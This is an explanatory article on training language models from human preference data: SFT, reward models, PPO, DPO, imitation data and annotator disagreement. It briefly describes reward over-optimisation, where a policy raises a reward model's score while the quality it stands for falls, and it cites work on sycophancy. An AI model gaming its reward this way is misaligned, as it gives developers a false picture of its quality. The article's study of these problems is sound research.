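# Training language models on human preference data: label quality, reward overfitting and distribution shift

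## How a language model is trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a language model's answers to turn the model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks, so developers then give the model a second, much smaller round of training. This round uses example answers that people have written and comparisons in which people have marked the better of two answers.

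Researchers first used the method around 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to many kinds of requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The InstructGPT recipe became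 standard, and most later methods are variations on it.

A prompt, x, is the text given to the model, and a response, y, is the text the model writes in reply. The model assigns each possible response a probability, π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a policy when it is viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and all the training described below shifts these probabilities.

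### Imitating example answers

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), annotators write a good response to each of several thousand prompts. Annotators are people a developer pays or asks to write or judge responses. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of −log π(y | x) over these examples, which makes the written responses more probable. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did the annotation, and the examples covered about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote some of the prompts, and customers trying earlier versions of the model wrote the rest.

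Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the practical limits of imitation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. Good examples are slow and expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct text for the model to copy. People often find it much easier to choose between two finished answers than to write an ideal one, which is the reason for collecting comparisons.

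### From comparisons to a score

A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. The developer samples two and shows them to an annotator, who marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair, with one response chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred the second reply. The label records only that choice, not whether the user made it because of the name or the added caution, or how much better the user thought the reply was.

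Annotators can also rank more than two responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs of responses.

People could not judge the millions of responses that a model writes during further training, so the developer trains a reward model to score them instead. Developers commonly build one by copying the fine-tuned model and replacing its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with a layer that produces one number, r(x, y). In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for instance, 4,096 numbers represent the prompt and response, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights together with the rest of the network.

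A score is not yet a prediction about what an annotator will choose. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Call the two responses a and b. The assumption is that

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. Gaps add, so if a scores 1 higher than b and b scores 1 higher than c, the model must predict an 88% chance that the annotator prefers a to c.

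Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters under which the labels in the dataset are most probable. For a pair in which the annotator chose a and rejected b, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

and training lowers its average over all pairs. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the rejected response is 1 point ahead it is 1.31. The size of the correction that a pair causes equals the probability that the reward model had given to the wrong outcome, so a pair ranked the right way round by 1 point pulls on the score gap with a force of 0.27, and a pair ranked the wrong way round by the same margin with a force of 0.73.

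The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot establish an absolute level of quality, as Liu and colleagues stress. A score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough to account for everybody's choices.

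### Optimising the policy

The developer now trains the policy to write responses that score well. Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it has seen. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the average is over prompts and the responses that the current policy π generates for them. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses sampled from π, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under π₀.

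The coefficient β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence from π₀. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, π₀ writes each half the time, and one scores 1 point higher than the other. With β = 1, the best policy under the objective writes the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. With β = 10, it writes that response only 52% of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes the lower-scoring response about once in 22,000 times. The smaller β is, the more the policy relies on the reward model's scores.

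Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

The original systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the score. PPO then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses somewhat more probable and the tokens of worse-than-expected responses somewhat less probable, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. The cycle repeats with fresh responses. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts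 for this stage had no human labels, so human judgement influenced the policy at this stage only through the reward model and the starting point π₀.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n: sample n responses from π₀, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. It needs no further training, but every answer takes n times as much computation to generate. Researchers commonly compute its KL divergence from π₀ with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence in small examples, where the exact value levels off because the sample almost always contains the best available response once n is large enough. Drawing more responses then changes almost nothing, while log n keeps growing. The formula is convenient for comparing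 best-of-n with reinforcement learning, but it can overstate the divergence.

### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning with a reward model requires running several large networks at once and sampling text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler way to optimise the same objective, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The derivation takes four steps.

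1. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form: π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The old probability of each response grows or shrinks according to its reward, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (For each prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the current policy and this one, so it is highest when the two coincide.)

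2. Solving that equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The trouble is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice.

3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, and it cancels.

4. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy: −log σ(β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))), with a the chosen response and b the rejected one.

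The policy thus also serves as a reward model, and its implicit score for a response is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. Lowering the loss raises the probability of a relative to b, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit score ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. With β = 0.1, a 73% prediction that a beats b requires the ratio of their probabilities to rise about 22,000-fold. If a is 200 tokens long and b's probability stays the same, each token of a needs to become only about 5% more probable.

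At the ideal optimum, DPO is equivalent to training a reward model and then using PPO, and it makes the same assumptions, including that each response has a single score. DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, whereas PPO trains on new responses, which are scored as the policy changes.

### Where other judges enter

People provided the demonstrations and comparisons used to train InstructGPT. Current pipelines get much of their training signal from other sources. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a general shift from human annotators to LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score responses in place of a person. For mathematics and code, developers also use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer against a known solution or running tests.

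*Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a fully open model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage used 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a small model wrote the rejected one. It also used 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses, and no human annotator compared the responses in either set.

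Other developers keep the reward model but change its form. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system in which rules or verifier models score tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, a judge model reasons about each response beside a fixed reference response, and the program converts the judge's confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports training a similar judge partly on human comparisons, so those human judgements reach the policy indirectly, through the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the largest change. Its developers dropped the conventional single-score reward model and had the policy itself judge responses against written criteria, using only a small set of human annotations. These models all have public weights, so their recipes are weak evidence of what the makers of closed models do.

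### Where the data can fail

The pipeline depends on the judgements at three points, whoever supplies them, and one of these is the labels. The loss treats the chosen response as the better one, and supervised fine-tuning treats every written example as worth imitating, so the model is trained on errors in either as if they were correct.

The reward model is fitted to a limited number of comparisons and has to generalize from them to responses that nobody has judged. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy has to generalize in the same way from the same kind of data.

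The preference data may also not match the model's later use. Annotators judge particular responses to particular prompts, but the policy keeps changing and users keep asking new things. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and more than 96% of its data was in English.

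## What example answers teach a model, and what they teach by accident

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns habits from example answers, also called instruction data, and all later training starts from those habits. A larger language model now often writes these answers instead of people. The loss is the same either way, and it makes the model pick up whatever the examples have in common, including features that nobody meant to teach.

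### The imitation loss

The fine-tuning loss on an example, −log π(y | x), splits into one term for each token of the response:

loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

The loss is a sum with one term for each token in the example answer, and a term is small if the model gave that token a high probability. All tokens have the same weight, so copying the style of the examples can lower the loss far more than getting a fact right. Suppose an example answer has 200 tokens, one of which names the city the user asked for. If training raises the probability of the right city from 10% to 90%, the loss falls by 2.2 nats. If training leaves the city at 10% but raises each of the other 199 tokens from 50% to 60%, because the model has picked up the tone and layout of the examples, the loss falls by 36 nats.

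A surprising token does have a stronger effect individually. The push towards each token is proportional to 1 minus its current probability, so the city name gets a push of 0.9 and the other tokens get only 0.5 each, but there are 199 of them. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes a loss that gives less weight to examples the model fits badly, to improve generalization. This would further weaken the push towards the city name.

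Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, may have seen this imbalance. They fine-tuned a model to play an arithmetic game from a picture of four cards, and with more fine-tuning it became worse at reading the cards. They suspect that the model fitted the many tokens of reasoning and neglected the few that name the cards, but did not test this.

### Errors that build up

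During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in the example. When it answers a user, it continues from tokens it wrote itself. If it makes a mistake that no annotator made, the examples don't show how to continue after it.

Researchers met the same problem in the late 1980s with a neural network that learned to drive a van from recordings of a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the path, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back to it.

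Such errors can build up quickly. If the model has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 63% chance of leaving within 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If it can never return, it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the path on average. Over 200 steps the average is about 114, so doubling the length roughly triples the number of steps off the path.

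For text, the calculation overstates the problem in some ways. A response that departs from the annotator's wording may be just as good. Pre-training has also exposed the model to far more text than the examples cover. And the model can go back and correct an error, and recent training data includes examples of such corrections. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long chains of thought, in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. Early in training, their models wrote very long responses that persisted with unproductive approaches. Later the responses became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more self-checking.

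The calculation understates the problem in other ways. Errors in text are not independent, because a false statement early in an answer makes later false statements that agree with it more likely. Responses are also much longer than 100 steps. Ren and colleagues allowed training responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and over that length even a 0.01% chance of error per token gives an 81% chance of at least one error.

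The remedy in robotics was to let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, and add those cases to the data. The nearest equivalent for a language model is training on its own responses. Song points out that using a stronger model's responses does the opposite, since it trains the policy on text it is unlikely to write.

### Quality against quantity

In 2023, instruction datasets could contain millions of examples. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000. The researchers took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and sampled 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers kept to one style. They chose which version of the model to keep by looking at answers to 50 held-out prompts, because perplexity, a measure derived from the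 average loss per token, did not track answer quality.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use when responding to users.

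The paper also reports smaller experiments meant to separate the causes. A 7-billion-parameter model did better after training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions are varied, than on 2,000 from wikiHow, where the titles are all "how to" questions. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the model's helpfulness score by 0.5 points on a 6-point scale. However, ChatGPT assigned the scores, and the two websites differ in more than variety.

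Later work on reasoning supports the emphasis on quality. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on several sets of about 20,000 examples. Three sets used the same math questions. The first had long chains of thought from a larger model, filtered for correct answers. The second had the same responses with the chains of thought removed, and the third had human-written solutions of mixed quality. A fourth set had long chains of thought for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target.

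| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Competition mathematics (AIME24) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Verified solutions with long reasoning | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
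| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse on all four tests. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' low quality, such as missing steps. But a Qwen model wrote the other solutions, so some of the difference may also come from how closely each set resembled what the trained model would write anyway.

The rise from 14.7% to 66.0% on competition mathematics is hard to describe as a change of format, which casts doubt on the superficial alignment hypothesis as an account of abilities. But the Countdown examples raised the score to 41.7% with almost no mathematical knowledge in them, so the knowledge needed was probably already in the model. A weaker pre-trained model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained almost nothing in mathematics from the same examples.

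How much extra examples help depends on what they contain. Ren and colleagues got 61.7% on AIME24 with eight passes through 2,500 examples and 48.0% with one pass through 20,000, using the same batch size and number of updates. Eight passes through all 20,000 gave 66.0%, but with batches eight times as large. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics. Its results on those tasks improved greatly when they trained it on several correct solutions per problem (about 39,000 in all) instead of one. They used another model to label the solution methods in their data and found 138, with larger datasets covering more of the rare ones. More examples therefore helped at least partly by adding variety, which is consistent with LIMA.

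### Copying a stronger model

Developers can get good-looking example answers cheaply by collecting them from another company's model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model learns from such answers. They collected ChatGPT's responses from about 50,000 shared conversations and two smaller sources, and trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal or better.

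However, the imitation models were no better than the models they started from on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem-solving, and were sometimes worse. One imitation model's answer about reinforcement learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but its claims were wrong. Crowd workers without expertise, or without time to check, could easily miss such errors. The same weakness may affect LIMA's results, which also depend on crowd workers' preferences.

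Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. Training on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs resembling one factual test quickly raised accuracy on that test towards ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need far more data or a better starting model.

Research since then has confirmed that the starting model matters. When Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on identical chains of thought, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse, and its responses stayed long, which suggests that it had copied the length of the reasoning without the substance. The 2023 finding that imitation helps only on tasks well represented in the examples has not held up for strong models, since training on mathematics alone also improved their performance in programming and science.

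The strongest available model does not always provide the best solutions for training. Hou and colleagues trained a student model on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and on solutions from a version of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning. Solutions from the reinforcement-trained version gave better results outside mathematics. With one solution per problem, the best mixture took 70% from that version and 30% from Qwen3-14B, and with the larger datasets it was 90% and 10%. These averages need some caution because the student scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after training on Qwen3-14B's solutions. Guessing on this multiple-choice test would give around 10%, so the student was probably failing to give its answers in the expected format. Part of the measured difference may therefore reflect format and not reasoning.

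### Facts the model did not know

An example answer may contain a fact that the model never learned in pre-training. Training raises the probability of that fact as it would for any other text, so the model is trained to state claims it has no basis for. Many researchers suspected that this would encourage hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples whose answers it did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

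*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that the words of a newly learned answer also become much more probable in unrelated contexts. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, its response imitates the answers that its training examples gave to unfamiliar questions. If that is right, examples that admit uncertainty on such questions should make the model admit it more often. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations* also notes that most of this research used short questions answered from memory and mixed several types of knowledge, so the linear relation may not hold for other tasks.

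One remedy is to test the model first and train it on examples it can mostly answer already. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier evidence that this gives higher test accuracy than training on all the data and preserves more of the model's existing knowledge. However, the model learns few new facts this way. Stopping training early should also help, because the model learns unfamiliar facts last. But long chains of thought can require many passes through the data, so a dataset with both unfamiliar facts and long chains of thought may have no good stopping point.

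### Memorising the rules of a task

Chu and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model learns a task or only the form used in training. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to play a card game, in which it had to combine four card values to make 24, and to navigate city streets. Then they changed the rules and stated the new ones in the prompt. Jacks, queens and kings, which had all counted as 10, now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, "left" and "right" replaced compass directions.

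Further supervised fine-tuning cut the share of correct steps in the text version of the navigation task from 80.8% to 1.3% under the new rules. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, from the same starting point and with the same amount of computation, raised it to 91.8%. In the text version of the card game, fine-tuning cut the success rate from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. The advantage of reinforcement learning depended partly on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The improvement in the card game was 5.99 points with ten checks and 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning also failed completely without some fine-tuning first, because the model's answers rambled and the program could not score them.

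Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to the prompts. Every training prompt stated the same rules, so the model could ignore them without increasing its loss. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, their fine-tuned Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the four moves. When the prompt gave new names but the program still accepted only the old ones, the model solved 93%, so it was ignoring that part of the prompt.

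When Lin and colleagues used random words for the moves in every training example, success with unseen move names rose to between 84% and 92%. Random words did not help with harder puzzles, but adding chains of thought did. On the largest puzzles with two boxes, the model then reached 40%, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning kept its lead in one case, a five-card version of the arithmetic game with a Llama model. It was also a weak baseline in places, since its Llama model solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

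Ren and colleagues point to the length of training. After one pass through their data, they too found that the model improved in mathematics but little or not at all elsewhere. Over eight passes, results outside mathematics fell at first and then rose above their starting level, though the model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Hou and colleagues point to the amount of data, since reinforcement learning had used eight responses per problem and fine-tuning only one. When the numbers were equal, fine-tuning generalized about as well as reinforcement learning, and with mixed sources it did better.

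These replies show that models trained by imitation can do more than memorise. They are weaker evidence that imitation can replace reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues took their chains of thought from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and Hou and colleagues' best mixtures came mostly from such a model.

### Filtering, deduplicating and generating examples

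The simplest filters select answers by popularity and form. For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues required a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and removed answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. The 0.5-point improvement came from all these rules together, so we can't tell from it which ones mattered.

Deduplication removes examples with the same or nearly the same prompt. Gudibande and colleagues removed repeated queries and non-English conversations, which reduced about 90,000 conversations to 50,000. They measured the remaining variety with BLEU, which scores overlapping sequences of words. On average, each query in their full dataset overlapped with its nearest neighbour by 8%, compared with 61% in an older instruction dataset. Their models still gained no factual knowledge, so varied wording is not enough to teach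 facts. They also dropped test prompts that overlapped with the training data by more than 20%, so that memorised answers would not inflate the results.

Developers can filter generated examples in mathematics and puzzles by sampling several responses to each problem, checking the final answers with a program and discarding the wrong ones. Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per problem and kept one that was correct. This check doesn't assess the reasoning that led to the answer, and strict filtering can discard useful text. When Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers to their 39,000 correct ones, results outside mathematics improved further, perhaps because many of the wrong responses contained correct intermediate steps. Removing problems that the model had never solved during reinforcement learning also helped, even though it left fewer examples.

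Most requests to an assistant have no answer that a program can check. An LLM judge can grade example answers to these requests, but it may reward the same surface qualities that the imitation loss does. In experiments by Gudibande and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', and both rated the imitation models highly while the models' factual accuracy stayed flat or fell.

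## Why annotators disagree, and what is lost when their answers are pooled

A preference pair usually has one label, but annotators who see the same pair often choose different responses. One of them may have made a mistake, they may want different things from an answer, or one may have had no preference and picked a response only because the task required it. These cases call for different remedies, but they can't be told apart in the training data.

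### How often annotators agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% for the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data. Two people who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

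Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. If chance agreement is 50%, raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. Chance agreement depends on how often the annotators use each label. If both pick the first response 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs by chance. Raw agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Many datasets also record how strongly an annotator prefers a response, for example on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Researchers measure agreement on these ratings with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. A disagreement between opposite ends of the scale therefore counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step.

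Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured agreement between annotators in two public datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). The average squared distance between two annotators' labels was therefore 73% of what chance would give in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2.

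Some of this disagreement is between annotators with only weak preferences. To exclude it, Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging only if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a strong preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this test. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. Most HelpSteer2 users would not have seen this disagreement, because its creators had removed pairs with high disagreement from the original release.

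### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
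| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both readings of the prompt are valid, and a third annotator could not settle which one the user meant.

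Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports this, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If one response is much longer than the other, length is an obvious explanation, but the annotator may have had another reason. The percentages are also rough, because when three of the researchers coded the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was just under 0.6 (kappa).

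In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined HH, an older Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. Three members of their lab relabelled 160 pairs, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". In 25% of pairs, the majority preferred the response that the original annotators had rejected, and in another 25% the majority called both responses bad. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.46.

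From the annotators' notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliable labels:

- The original annotator made a mistake. A user who liked the idea of board games asked for other suggestions for a date, and the annotator chose a reply that only talked about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.
- The question was subjective and the annotator knew nothing about the user. For a visitor to San Diego, one reply suggested Legoland and the other suggested shopping and craft beer.
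- Annotators used different criteria. Some preferred a reply that recommended software straight away, and others preferred one that asked about the user's budget first.
- Annotators used the same criterion but set the bar differently. Faced with two weak replies about meeting people in a new city, one annotator might call both useless and another might find one slightly better.
- Both responses were harmful. In one pair, both replies helped a user plan a burglary.
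- Both responses were wrong or irrelevant. In one pair, neither reply showed any grasp of the joke that the user was explaining.

When the three relabellers disagreed with each other, the cause was differing thresholds in 37% of cases, differing criteria in 29% and subjective questions in 28%. Only 2% involved a clear mistake in the original label. Mistakes probably explain a larger share of the 25% of pairs in which the relabellers jointly overturned the original choice. But that 25% also includes differences in taste between the relabellers, who were three researchers from one lab, and the people who first labelled the data, so it is not an error rate.

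Among the pairs in which the relabellers judged both responses bad, harmful content accounted for 39% and false or irrelevant content for 36%. The original annotators still had to choose one response, and the reward model then learned to score that response higher. An option to reject both would have kept these pairs out of the comparisons. Current models are less likely to produce two harmful replies, so this problem is probably rarer in newer data.

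### Labels that record no preference

The explanations so far assume that each annotator preferred one of the responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference only when asked, so the wording of a question can change the answer.

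Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is a view the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems important, and might form differently next time. A measurement artefact comes from confusion or inattention. A genuine preference is one the annotator would express again under different conditions.

They propose four tests to tell these apart:

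- Show the annotator the same item again later. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Change the wording but keep the meaning. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- Swap the order of the two responses. A changed choice suggests that the annotator is not reading carefully.
- Compare an annotator's answers to several items about the same value. Answers that don't fit together suggest that the annotator has no settled position.

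None of these tests can detect annotators who understand the question differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all four, as will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, but clearer instructions might remove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, an existing dataset in which some annotators had scored the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of near-identical prompts scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. In about half of those, the responses differed, which could justify different scores. In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were all the same. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is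 a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They relied largely on the content, and classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might hold about them. The 44 cases therefore show that annotators contradict themselves, but the split between types depends on the researchers' judgement.

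One analysis examined the effect of wording using *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and there were only three pairs.

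Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The paper's main claim, and the result most relevant to training, is that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. If so, inconsistency adds random noise to the pooled labels and also makes them more permissive.

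The headline figure of 18.7% may combine two results. An appendix describes the test as drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing the five from the consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing them from the inconsistent half flipped it for 11 (7%). Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, removing one would move the average by only 6.6 points. PluriHarms also consists of prompts chosen because people were likely to disagree about them, so many votes were close and easy to flip.

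The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it relies on variance. An annotator who rates everything about privacy at 90 counts as more consistent than one who distinguishes harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may have been more discerning, which would also help explain why their average ratings were lower.
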